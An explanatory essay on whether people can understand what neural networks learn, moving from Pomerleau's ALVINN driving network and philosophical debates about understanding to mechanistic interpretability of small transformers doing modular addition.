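# Can people understand what a learning system has found, or must they take its results as a black box?

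## The question and the terms it needs

In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts numbers inside a computer system until its outputs fit a set of examples. The result is a learned solution, a procedure that is stored in those numbers and that no programmer wrote. Learned solutions now choose chess moves, predict the shapes of proteins and find mathematical proofs. People can use these results without understanding how the system reached them, and a system used this way is a black box. By the early 1990s, when a neural network first drove a car any distance on a public highway, it was already a practical question whether people must treat learned solutions as black boxes or can understand them in ideas of their own.

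### A driving network that followed the grass

Dean Pomerleau, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, built a system called ALVINN that steered a vehicle from camera images. A person drove for a few minutes while the system learned from the images and the driver's steering, and then the system drove alone. His thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), describes a network he trained on two miles of a four-lane divided highway. It then drove for about four miles, swerving slightly when other cars came by, until it reached a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge and swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take the wheel.

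The network had trouble on the bridge because it had come to depend on the grass to the left of the road. Grass grew there all along the training stretch, and in the camera image it made a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The triangle grew as the vehicle drifted left, so its size was a good guide to how sharply to steer back to the right. On the bridge, a barrier replaced the grass. When Pomerleau ran the same network on test images with a guardrail in that corner, its steering error was more than double its average for the whole test set.

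### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a large formula made of small, similar units in layers. ALVINN's input layer held 960 numbers, the brightness values of a picture 30 pixels by 32. A middle layer, which engineers call "hidden" because it touches neither the camera nor the steering, had four units. The output layer had 30, each standing for one steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. Every hidden and output unit does the same sum:

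a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the numbers coming in. The unit multiplies each by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant b, and puts the total through a fixed curve σ, which in ALVINN squeezed it into the range from −1 to 1. The result is the unit's activation, a. Activations change with every picture, while the weights stay fixed after training. Engineers also call the weights parameters, and usually count the constants among them. In the lecture slides *ALVINN*, Waibel counts 3,994 parameters in this network: 961 × 4 leading into the hidden layer and 5 × 30 leading out of it.

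Training is the search for good weights. The procedure feeds in a picture and compares the network's output with what the driver did. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, shifts all the weights a little in the better direction, and moves on to the next picture. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes the general hope that training will find a function that also gives correct outputs for inputs outside the training set.

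This procedure takes no account of why the driver steered as he did. The network can lower its error by using anything that goes along with the right answer, whether grass or a lane marker. Pomerleau doubted that a longer training drive would have fixed this. Bridges are rare, so a network could still lower its total error by following the grass and being badly wrong on the few pictures without it. Instead, he added or changed a patch of uniform brightness in three out of four presentations of the pictures, usually towards an upper corner, so that the corners were no longer a reliable guide. The resulting network's best run was 21.2 miles on the same highway, over the same bridge, and ended only when the road changed width.

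### Why the weights do not explain themselves

Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), which includes Pomerleau's recollections, reports that the network was too opaque to read and that he discovered the grass was the cause of the fault only after extensive tests with different visual stimuli. In his thesis, however, Pomerleau explains the fault with a picture of the network's weights, in which light squares are positive and dark squares negative. Large weights run from the upper corners of the image to all four hidden units, while the middle and bottom of the image have little influence. He may well have tested first and drawn the weights afterwards, but for this fault, in this small network, the weights did show the cause.

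Somebody who knew what a highway looks like could see that fault in the network's weights, but other faults did not show there at all. Pomerleau trained another network on a road without left turns, and he writes that it was hard to infer from its weights that anything was wrong. He exposed the gap with a method he called sensitivity analysis. He presented the network with road images, varied the position and heading of the road step by step, and recorded how strongly the network favoured the correct steering direction. Wherever the road called for a left turn, the network suppressed the correct answer.

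The same method cleared up a puzzle in a network that drove well. Two of its four hidden units appeared to do harm, since they pushed against the correct steering direction for almost every position of the road. Pomerleau discovered their function only when he measured their effect on the other output units and found that they suppressed the wrong directions. A weight has no meaning by itself because its contribution depends on the activation it multiplies and on everything later in the network. For example, a negative weight makes a positive contribution when it multiplies a negative activation.

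It is also hard to find a network's solution in its weights. Shultz and Elman observed in 1993 that diagrams of weights occasionally yield an insight, but are more often striking for how complicated they are and how much they differ between networks that have learned the same problem. Even a complete mathematical description may not help. Freeborn explains that a network built from the most common kind of unit today amounts to a surface made of flat pieces joined together. That description is exact, but someone who has it still cannot say what makes the network label one photograph a cat and not another. ALVINN had only a few thousand weights, while current networks have millions or billions.

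In the autumn of 2026, several groups had large language models, which are networks trained on text, read the weights of other networks. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra received about 17,000 weights from small game-playing networks as a plain list, with no tools and no way to run the networks. It reliably reconstructed the layout of the games but missed the mechanics, such as which action whacks a mole. An auditor would care most about the mechanics. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude named the Atari game correctly in 14 of 15 attempts on three networks and in none of five on a fourth. Each correct answer depended on noticing that a few locations in the game's memory had unusually large weights, and then on remembering what a well-known game stores there. Only the first step is reading the weights. The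 same is true of Pomerleau's picture, where the weights pointed to a corner and he knew from the highway that it was grass.

A reader can also guess correctly about a network without understanding its weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a network with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs looks like one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, before anybody reads its weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026), whose experiment trained a language model to work out a tiny network's answers from its weights, attributes the bottleneck to chaining the operations together, since the model had all the numbers. These are early results about machine readers, and people may fail for other reasons, but they fit Pomerleau's experience that someone can have every number and still not know what the numbers do together.

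A system is opaque to people who do not grasp how it reaches its outputs, and it can remain so even when they can inspect every weight. The opposite is conceptual understanding, which means grasping why a solution works and when it would fail, in ideas a person can hold in mind and reuse. For example, "It steers by the size of the grass patch" replaces 3,994 numbers with one short sentence, and anyone who knew it could have predicted the failure at the bridge. The explanation is also incomplete, and Pomerleau admitted that he could not interpret some large weights in another of his networks. Philosophers disagree about how much of a system a person can leave unexplained and still claim to understand it.

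### Output, model and subject matter

"Understanding what the system found" can mean understanding its output, the model that produced the output, or the subject matter the output is about. With a satellite navigation app, different people may understand each of these. A visitor to an unfamiliar town understands the instruction "turn left after the bridge" without knowing how the app chose the route or how traffic moves in that town. The programmer who wrote the route-finding routine understands the model, but she has never been to the town and cannot follow the directions if the app gives them in Hungarian. A local taxi driver who has never opened the app understands the subject matter, because he knows which streets get congested at five o'clock and why.

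ALVINN's output was plain (steer left, steer right), and Pomerleau already knew about roads. He lacked only an understanding of the model, which he wanted so that the vehicle would stay on the road. Scientists often face a different gap in understanding. Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, described to Scientific American an imagined network trained on old mammograms to identify the women who later developed breast cancer. It relies on markers in the tissue that no doctor knows about. A physician can easily read its output, a high risk, but understands neither the model nor the biology it has detected. Here the reason for looking inside the model is to learn about cancer.

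Being able to inspect a system may not be enough to understand what it has found. Someone might trace which patches of a mammogram raise the system's score and still not know what those patches are or why they precede a tumour. Pomerleau's discovery about his network likewise taught him nothing about how to drive.

### Correct answers and machines that understand

Whether people understand a learned solution is separate from whether its output is correct. ALVINN steered acceptably for four miles by relying on a cue that was bound to fail, and it would have passed a test limited to that stretch. After Pomerleau analysed the network trained without left turns, he knew precisely where it would go wrong, but it kept making those errors. Understanding a system does not repair it, but it does tell people where to expect errors that their tests have not yet found.

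Whether people can understand what a system has found is a separate question from whether the system itself understands anything. On the second question, sceptics hold, in Freeborn's summary, that such systems mimic competence without any grasp of meaning, while their opponents think that some real understanding best explains what the systems can do, including tasks they were not trained for. Freeborn himself proposes a deliberately minimal standard: a system understands a property of something if it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects stably to the thing in question and supports reliable prediction. He argues that many networks meet this standard, though in a fragmented way.

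Even if he is right, it is still an open question whether any person understands the network. A colleague may understand tax law thoroughly although nobody can explain how her brain does it, and a pocket calculator understands nothing although its designers can explain every step.

### Looking back, or letting the system work

Some researchers want to examine a learned solution and find out what it does. Vincenzo Innocente, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, told Scientific American that as a scientist he was not satisfied with a machine that only tells cats from dogs, because he wanted to be able to say how they differ. Michael Tyka, a biophysicist at Google, complained in the same article that the knowledge ends up in the network rather than in us.

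The other attitude is to let the system do its work and judge it by its results. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, defended this view by pointing out that people trust their brains all the time with no idea how they work. He is right that people often rely on things they don't understand, but this is a weaker argument for relying on a new machine. People have long experience of where human judgement fails, whereas ALVINN had driven well for four miles on a road with no bridge.

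Another argument for accepting a black box is that people may be unable to understand what is inside it. Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that a machine explaining itself to people could at some point be like "explaining Shakespeare to a dog". This differs from Baldi's doubt that people need to understand, so evidence against one view does not refute the other. Lipson had earlier avoided the problem by writing Eureqa with Michael Schmidt. The program searches for short formulas instead of training a network, and it recovered Newtonian laws of motion from observations of swinging pendulums. Its models usually have about a dozen parameters. Other researchers replied that such transparent methods work well once someone has stated a problem as a set of abstract facts, but less well for extracting facts from raw images or sound.

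Pomerleau argued that a black-box solution to a hard problem can be useful. Part of his thesis develops ways to estimate how reliable a network is in the current situation, which a user can apply without knowing what the network does. But he also thought it was critical to know a system's limits and the reasons for them when mistakes can be catastrophic.

Philosophical argument and formal measures bear on what would count as enough understanding. Evidence on whether people can reach it comes from dissections of small and large networks and from tests of the resulting explanations. Evidence on what understanding adds once people have the output, and on what can substitute for it, comes from experiments on people, case studies from science and mathematics, and the working practice of those who already rely on black boxes.

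## Philosophical arguments about what counts as understanding

Pomerleau could explain in one sentence why his network swerved at the bridge, though he could not say what each of its weights did. Whether that explanation is enough depends on what he wanted to understand, and philosophers of science use "understanding" to mean several different things.

Explanatory understanding, or understanding why something happens, means grasping a correct explanation of it or coming close to one. Pomerleau understood the swerve in this way. Objectual understanding means grasping a whole domain and how the things in it are connected, whether or not the connections are causal. A botanist who can place any plant among its relatives understands a good deal about plants, even if she cannot explain why any of them evolved. Functional understanding means knowing what a thing does and what it is for. A safety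 driver who had spent a month in Pomerleau's vehicle might have known that it kept its lane on the open highway and went wrong at bridges, and could have used it sensibly without knowing about the grass.

It is not obvious how to tell whether somebody has grasped an explanation or only memorised it. The philosopher Henk de Regt adopted a test from the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman. By this test, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it in a given situation without doing the exact calculation. An oracle that predicted every observation perfectly, but gave nobody a feeling for what to expect next, would fail. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) applies the test to models of the brain.

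Someone who has every number in a network can still fail to understand it. Gao and Ganguli make this point in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015), but they also describe a linear network of 5,000 units whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. Six numbers are then enough to describe what all the units are doing at any moment, and a person might hope to reason about six numbers. Nobody has shown that the networks people most want to understand can be described with so few.

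### Whether understanding must rest on truths

Any explanation short enough to hold in mind will leave things out, and many good ones also contain falsehoods. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as if they had no size and never attracted each other, which is false of every real gas. Some philosophers hold that understanding must still rest on truths, as knowledge does. Others, including de Regt, Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik, deny this because scientists so often gain understanding from idealisations, deliberate simplifications that they know to be untrue.

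Chirimuuta sides with those who deny it, and her example is a method for reading intended arm movements from the brain. Each neuron in the motor cortex fires most strongly for one preferred direction of movement. The method, which dates from 1986, multiplies each neuron's preferred direction d by its firing rate r and adds up the results:

v = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₙdₙ

The sum v points roughly where the arm is meant to go. The method assumes that a neuron's firing rate follows a cosine curve with the angle between the movement and the neuron's preferred direction, and that preferred directions are spread evenly. Neuroscientists now believe that both assumptions are false. The uneven spread distorts movements reconstructed from recordings, but when someone steers a cursor live, the brain compensates. Laboratories used the method for nearly three decades, and anyone can easily see how it behaves.

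Someone who thinks understanding requires truth can reasonably reply that the neurons' combined activity may indeed indicate a direction, or close enough, and that this idea provides the explanation while the false assumptions only simplify the calculation. If so, the disagreement is largely about which parts of an explanation can be false without doing harm. "It steers by the grass" is also an idealisation, since the network used a little of the rest of the picture too, but it is true about what mattered at the bridge. If Pomerleau had believed that the network followed the lane markings, he would have felt that he understood it just as well, but he would have been unprepared for the concrete barrier. Even someone who tolerates falsehoods in an explanation therefore has good reason to insist on the truth about what makes the difference to the outcome.

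### Sullivan's argument that the link matters and the hidden workings do not

The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks whether scientists can understand a phenomenon with the help of a network that they do not understand. She thinks they can, and her argument has four premises:

1. Understanding how a model works is different from using the model to understand something in the world.
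2. Scientists regularly explain things with models whose workings they leave partly hidden, and uncovering the workings would often add nothing to the explanation.
3. Neural networks are not completely hidden from their builders, who know how they trained and tested them and can find out roughly which parts of an input matter.
4. Networks that are equally opaque can provide very different amounts of understanding, depending on how much evidence connects them to the phenomenon.

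She concludes that the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, not opacity. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to explain.

For the second premise, Sullivan uses the example of the factorial, the product of all the whole numbers up to a given one (7! is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). A programmer can write a routine that keeps a running product, or one that computes 7! by first computing 6!, and so on down. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials doesn't have to know which routine it uses to explain the weather.

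Her other example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know why so many cities are segregated. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest free square whenever fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves, the coins had sorted themselves into separate areas. The lesson is the same whether somebody uses coins or a computer, and whatever order the coins move in. The model showed that mild preferences could produce segregation, but not that they do so in real cities. Researchers found some limited evidence of that only years later. Until then, the model did not explain segregation in any actual city, even though everybody understood the model completely.

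The fourth premise rests on a comparison of three networks. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York built one called Deep Patient, trained it on the medical records of about 700,000 people and used it to predict 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia. One of the researchers, Joel Dudley, admitted that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Another network classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless, and its makers claim it does better than dermatologists. A third guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. When given five pictures each of a gay person and a straight person, it correctly identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women.

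Sullivan considers the three networks equally opaque. The melanoma network can nevertheless add to what physicians understand, because extensive research already connects the look of a mole with cancer. Deep Patient suggests correlations that somebody would still have to investigate. The makers of the dating-site network took its success as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both the face and sexual orientation. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones, and much of the other evidence was against the theory. Of the three networks, this one had the weakest link to the phenomenon it was meant to explain, and Sullivan finds that it gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

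### The reply that the network still has to be understood

Sullivan's critics accept that the link matters but deny that this makes understanding the network unimportant. They are right that her comparison cannot show it is unimportant, because the three networks she compares have different links but are equally opaque. Similarly, if a gardener gives three plants different amounts of fertiliser but the same amount of water, and they grow to different heights, she learns something about the effect of fertiliser but not of water.

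The critics also reject the analogy with factorials. Someone who does not know how a routine computes 7! still knows exactly what it computes, because a one-line definition gives the right answer for every number. No such definition exists for a network that reads handwritten digits. Even if every picture is 28 pixels by 28 and each pixel is either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, or about 10²³⁶. People can recognise a seven when they see one, but they have no short rule that sorts all these pictures, and none that describes which digit the network assigns to each. They therefore know neither the network's method nor exactly what function it computes.

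The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes functional transparency (knowing what algorithm a system carries out), structural transparency (knowing how the code implements that algorithm) and run transparency (knowing what happened in a particular run, on a particular machine and data). Engineers can have a neural network's code and a record of every number it computed during a run, and still lack functional transparency.

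Sullivan's third premise relies partly on saliency maps, which colour the parts of a picture that affected a network's answer. These maps have exposed some bad networks, such as one that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. But a basic saliency map measures only how the output would change if each pixel of one picture changed very slightly. The map for the next picture may look different, and even a hundred sensible maps do not guarantee that the network uses sensible features in general. Many post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour that people construct after training by a separate method, share this limitation.

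The theory of why networks work on new cases is also incomplete. When researchers shuffled the labels of a set of training pictures at random, so that there was no pattern to learn, their networks memorised the wrong labels. Given the correct labels, such networks learn something that carries over to new pictures, even though they could evidently have memorised those labels too. As long as scientists do not know why a network succeeds, it may be succeeding for a reason that has nothing to do with the phenomenon they are studying.

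### Both positions on the deep patient network

Deep Patient had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. Its builders suspected this was because doctors test so many people for diabetes at routine check-ups that having had the test does little to predict who will develop the disease. Sullivan infers that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, and she counts this as link uncertainty.

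To settle the matter, researchers would have to find out whether the network actually relies on test orders, and whether the things it relies on have anything to do with how the disease develops. The first question is about the network and the second is about patients, so a clinical trial cannot answer the first, nor can taking the network apart answer the second.

Sullivan is right that looking inside a model would not be enough to understand what it has found, and that most of what is inside could stay unexamined. But her critics are right that some of it must be examined, because researchers cannot gather evidence linking diabetes to something in the records until they know what that something is. The melanoma network seems to need less examination only because dermatologists already knew what to look for in a mole, so most of the understanding came before the network. If the network had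 found a new sign of cancer, somebody would have had to identify the sign before anyone could study it.

The two sides also expect different amounts of understanding. Schelling's board shows how segregation could come about. Deep patient shows that medical records contain enough information to predict schizophrenia. That fact about medical records is worth knowing, but it does not describe even a possible cause of schizophrenia. A physician who learns which conditions tend to occur together gains some objectual understanding. To know why her patient fell ill, she needs more than the prediction and the knowledge that such predictions are usually right.

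### Understanding the recipe instead of the result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, propose that people can understand a neural network through its architecture (how the units connect), its objective (what counts as an error) and its learning rule (how errors change the weights), rather than through its trained weights. They observe that the code for a network that learns to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines, and that students learn to understand it in an ordinary course. Nobody has a comparable grasp of the millions of weights that result.

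Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on compression, meaning whether a system can be reduced to a short set of rules. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player needs only three rules to never lose. People have been writing instruction books for Go for a very long time without finding a short set of rules that plays well. Even counting only 100 plausible moves at each of 800 turns, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games. Lillicrap and Kording think the difficulty comes more from the world than from the network. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns carry them and that a famous song has red ones, and they could not derive all these facts from any principle. Lillicrap and Kording report that engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could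 not make sense of even the shrunken versions.

They also consider whether a compact description might exist at some middle level, as temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking individual molecules. They doubt it, because gas molecules are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

The training procedure explains a good deal. Anyone who understood Pomerleau's procedure could have predicted that his network would exploit whatever accompanied the right answer. But Pomerleau wrote the procedure himself, and he did not learn from it that the network relied on grass. The same procedure can produce many different solutions, and someone about to ride in the vehicle would want to know which one the network has found.

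Lillicrap and Kording also set a very high standard for understanding the trained network. They would like a description from which an engineer could write a strong image recogniser or Go player directly, without training a network. Such a description may well be unattainable for Go. But the sentence about the grass explained the swerve, even though nobody could build a steering system from it. They concede that a description that leaves things out can help to predict something as limited as an eye movement. They are most pessimistic about complete working descriptions, and many people who ask why a system did something want much less. They also wrote in 2019, and researchers have since examined the inner workings of many more networks.

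### How a network learns and what it learns

Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, separates two dimensions of opacity that the phrase "black box" combines. People may not know how a network learns, meaning how training changes its function in response to the data. They may also not know what it has learned, meaning which features of the data it now relies on. Researchers can make progress on one without making progress on the other. For example, they have followed a network's layers through training on made-up patterns of dots, where it did not matter what the dots stood for.

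*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024) describes an experiment in which physicists found out what a network relied on without interpreting any of the network's weights. They had trained it to pick out simulated collisions that had produced a hypothetical new particle. Such collisions form a bump in a histogram around the particle's mass. The physicists gave each collision a weight equal to one divided by the height of the histogram at that point, which flattened the bump and removed the information about mass. This was enough to reduce the network to guessing in one version of the simulated physics. In another version, they also had to remove a quantity that reflects the angles at which electrons and positrons fly off.

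Boge proposes that the network had a functional concept proxy for mass, a part that does for one task what a concept would do for a human reasoner. He does not conclude that it had the concept itself, because it had learned nothing about particles that collide and decay and would have failed at any task that required the connection. In another of his examples, a network with a narrow layer of three units learned to predict the swing of a simulated pendulum. One unit came to track the damping and another the spring constant, though nobody had given the network either quantity, and the third hardly responded to anything.

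Engineers say a network has a Clever Hans problem when it succeeds by relying on a proxy that won't hold elsewhere, such as Pomerleau's grass. The name comes from a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his questioner for signs of when to stop tapping his hoof. Boge is more interested in the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans problem. A network trained on a vast and poorly understood set of data finds features that do generalise, but no human has a concept for them. Its predictions are right, but it probably couldn't explain them to anyone, because it has only proxies and no real concepts.

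The physicists' method would not help with an Actually Smart Hans. They could flatten the histogram for mass because they already had the idea of mass and suspected that it mattered. Similarly, the pendulum researchers recognised the damping and the spring constant from the textbook equation. The difficulty is probably greatest when a network sorts data into groups without human labels, because then even the groups it produces may have no name.

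Boge's problem is real, but it need not be permanent. In the nineteenth century, Johannes Rydberg found a formula for the spacing of the lines in the light that atoms emit. It fitted the measurements but did not explain them. Decades later, Niels Bohr explained the formula with a model of the atom that relied on concepts Rydberg did not have, and he claimed that the formula had strongly influenced the model. However, Rydberg's formula fits on one line, so Bohr could study it directly. A physicist who hopes to repeat his success with a neural network must first extract something short enough to study.

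### Whether better prediction costs understanding

Philosophers have argued about whether such extraction would help in neuroscience. Chirimuuta maintains that models of the brain involve a trade-off between accurate prediction and understanding. She contrasts the 1986 method of adding up preferred directions with a 2012 recurrent neural network (a network that feeds its own activity back into itself), which predicts arm movements from neural activity far more accurately. She argues that even if somebody wrote out the trained network's equations, they would be nonlinear and have far too many terms for a neuroscientist to sense what changing one term would do. Her argument implicitly draws on De Regt's test, which the network fails.

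Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that complex models are harder to understand but deny that people therefore learn less about the brain from them. In their example, Bob and Alice both want to predict a quantity that depends on five factors. Bob's model is x₁ + x₂, which he can work out perfectly in his head. Alice estimates 0.8x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄, sometimes mixes up the multipliers and always forgets the fifth factor. Bob understands his model completely and Alice understands hers only partly, but her predictions are better, and Crook and Kästner argue that she understands the phenomenon better.

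The example shows that a partial grasp of a good model can be worth more than a full grasp of a poor one. It is weaker as an answer to Chirimuuta, because it measures understanding by predictive accuracy, and she already grants that complex models predict better. Alice can also do her sum in her head, though badly, whereas nobody can work through a large recurrent network that way. Crook and Kästner leave it as an empirical question whether scientists actually gain deeper understanding from complex models.

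Their cases from research are more persuasive. In a study of working memory, neuroscientists trained some networks with connections that change strength briefly after use, and others without. Both kinds could hold an item in memory despite distractions, but the networks with changeable connections coped better when they lost some connections, and their activity looked more like that of the prefrontal cortex in primates. The neuroscientists gained evidence about what such connections may do in a brain by comparing two recipes, much as Lillicrap and Kording recommend. The evidence from vision is mixed. Single units in artificial networks specialise in ways that resemble neurons in the visual system, but the networks tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people use shape. A model can predict well and still work differently from the thing it models, which is another example of Sullivan's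 link uncertainty.

Better prediction does not seem to require a loss of understanding. But the older models gave people a sense of what would happen if something changed, and Chirimuuta is right that writing out a network's equations would not by itself restore that.

### Five candidate criteria

Some philosophers, known as reliabilists, think a process's proven reliability can justify believing its results without any insight into how it works. That view addresses when to believe a result, while Crook and Kästner address when someone understands it. They look for the ability to make rough predictions, answer a wide range of questions, and carry out or at least describe an intervention. The physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues add a social test, under which a machine has understood something scientific only if it can pass the insight on to a human expert. This test could mislead, since someone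 may understand a subject but teach it badly, or explain it fluently by reciting. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, seeks a numerical criterion instead.

These arguments suggest five abilities that could count as evidence that a person understands a learned solution:

- Predict: she can say roughly what the system will do with a new input before anyone runs it. The safety driver could do this near bridges from experience alone, so the ability does not prove that she knows why.
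- Intervene: she can say what to change in order to get a different result, and the change works. Pomerleau altered the corners of his training pictures and got a network that crossed the bridge.
- Simplify: she can replace the weights with a description short enough to reason with, and the description is true about whatever makes the difference.
- Transfer: she can use the idea on another problem. Someone who had learned from the grass what training tends to reward would ask of deep patient whether it was following the illness or the doctors.
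- Teach: she can explain the solution to another person, who can then do some of these things without her help.

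## Small networks taken apart step by step

In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording doubted that anyone would find a compact description of what a trained network does. Within a few years, several groups had found such descriptions for very small networks by reverse engineering them. This field is called mechanistic interpretability, and its researchers study a network's weights and activations to try to recover the algorithm it runs.

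Researchers look for features and circuits. A feature is a unit or a direction in a network's activations that represents some property of the input, such as the unit that tracked a pendulum's damping in Boge's example. A direction is a fixed weighted sum of many units' activations. Researchers need the idea because a property may show up only in a combination of units, not in any single unit. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable function. These definitions are loose, and Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) admit in a footnote to *A Toy Model of Universality* that a feature is surprisingly hard to define satisfactorily.

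### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known success concerns addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Hours on a clock add the same way modulo 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at ten ends at one.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training sums right but most of the others wrong, so it had evidently memorised the training sums. They kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the training sums it began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed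 jump grokking.

The network had found a general method, and Nanda and colleagues worked out what it was. It has three steps.

First, the network turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. At k = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go once round the circle in order. At k = 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before.

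Second, it adds the angles of the two inputs, using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

There is no separate step for the remainder, because anything that goes all the way round a circle comes back to where it started.

Third, it gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

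The score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise. The network does this at several frequencies, adds up the scores for each c, and outputs the c with the highest total.

The method is easy to try by hand on 3 + 5 modulo 7, with the single frequency k = 1. One step round the circle is then 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 3 has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, and the number 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The identities give

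cos(w(3 + 5)) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62

sin(w(3 + 5)) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78

The third step then produces these scores:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The answer is 1, which is right, since 8 leaves a remainder of 1. It leads its nearest rivals by 0.38.

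With 113 numbers on the circle, the points are much closer together. The right answer still scores highest, but the candidates next to it score 0.9985, only 0.0015 less. Training rewards a network for giving the right answer a high probability, and to do that with so small a lead, the network would have to multiply its scores by several thousand. That would take large weights, which this training procedure penalised.

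Another single frequency would do no better. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 lands one place from the right one, because 14 × 8 is 112, and it too scores 0.9985. But at k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. Different wrong answers score close to the right one at different frequencies, so adding the scores separates the right answer from all the others. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores about 2.6.

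McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the modulus. By their formula, if four frequencies are picked at random for modulus 113, there is at least a 50% chance that the right answer will outscore every other answer by more than a tenth of the top score. For a modulus a hundred times larger, eight frequencies are enough.

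### How Nanda and colleagues checked their account

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. This alone did not show that the network used the waves to compute its answers, so they removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is near zero when the network assigns the correct answer a probability close to 1. The intact network's loss was 0.00000024.

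Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores raised the loss sharply, while removing any other single frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the network's other computations had been making its performance slightly worse.

They ran a similar test one step earlier, on the 512 hidden units that feed the scores. Their account implies that only ten directions in those units' activations matter, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only these ten directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the units with values computed from a short trigonometric formula for each unit, and the network made no more mistakes than before.

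The account also explained the sudden jump. At each stage of training, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training sums and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400 it relied on them more and more, but its performance on new sums hardly changed, so the outputs alone would not have revealed the shift. It started getting new sums right only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as it shed what it had memorised.

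*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still calls grokking the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely. It also describes a theory in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one. The theory predicted that a network could also "ungrok", or lose its ability to generalise, and experiments confirmed this. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues had needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to track, and they could not say in advance when the jump would come.

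### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that this is only one of the ways neural networks can add. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 and called this method the "clock". Its second step requires the network to multiply numbers that depend on its two inputs. A transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, which lets one input control how much of another gets through. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it could not vary, the network still learned to add perfectly, but by another method, which they called the "pizza".

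The pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs. On an ordinary clock face, the points halfway between 2 and 4 and between 1 and 5 both lie towards 3, while the point halfway between 8 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. These pairs all add up to 6 modulo 12, and their halfway points lie on one line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum from the line the halfway point is on, or from the pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

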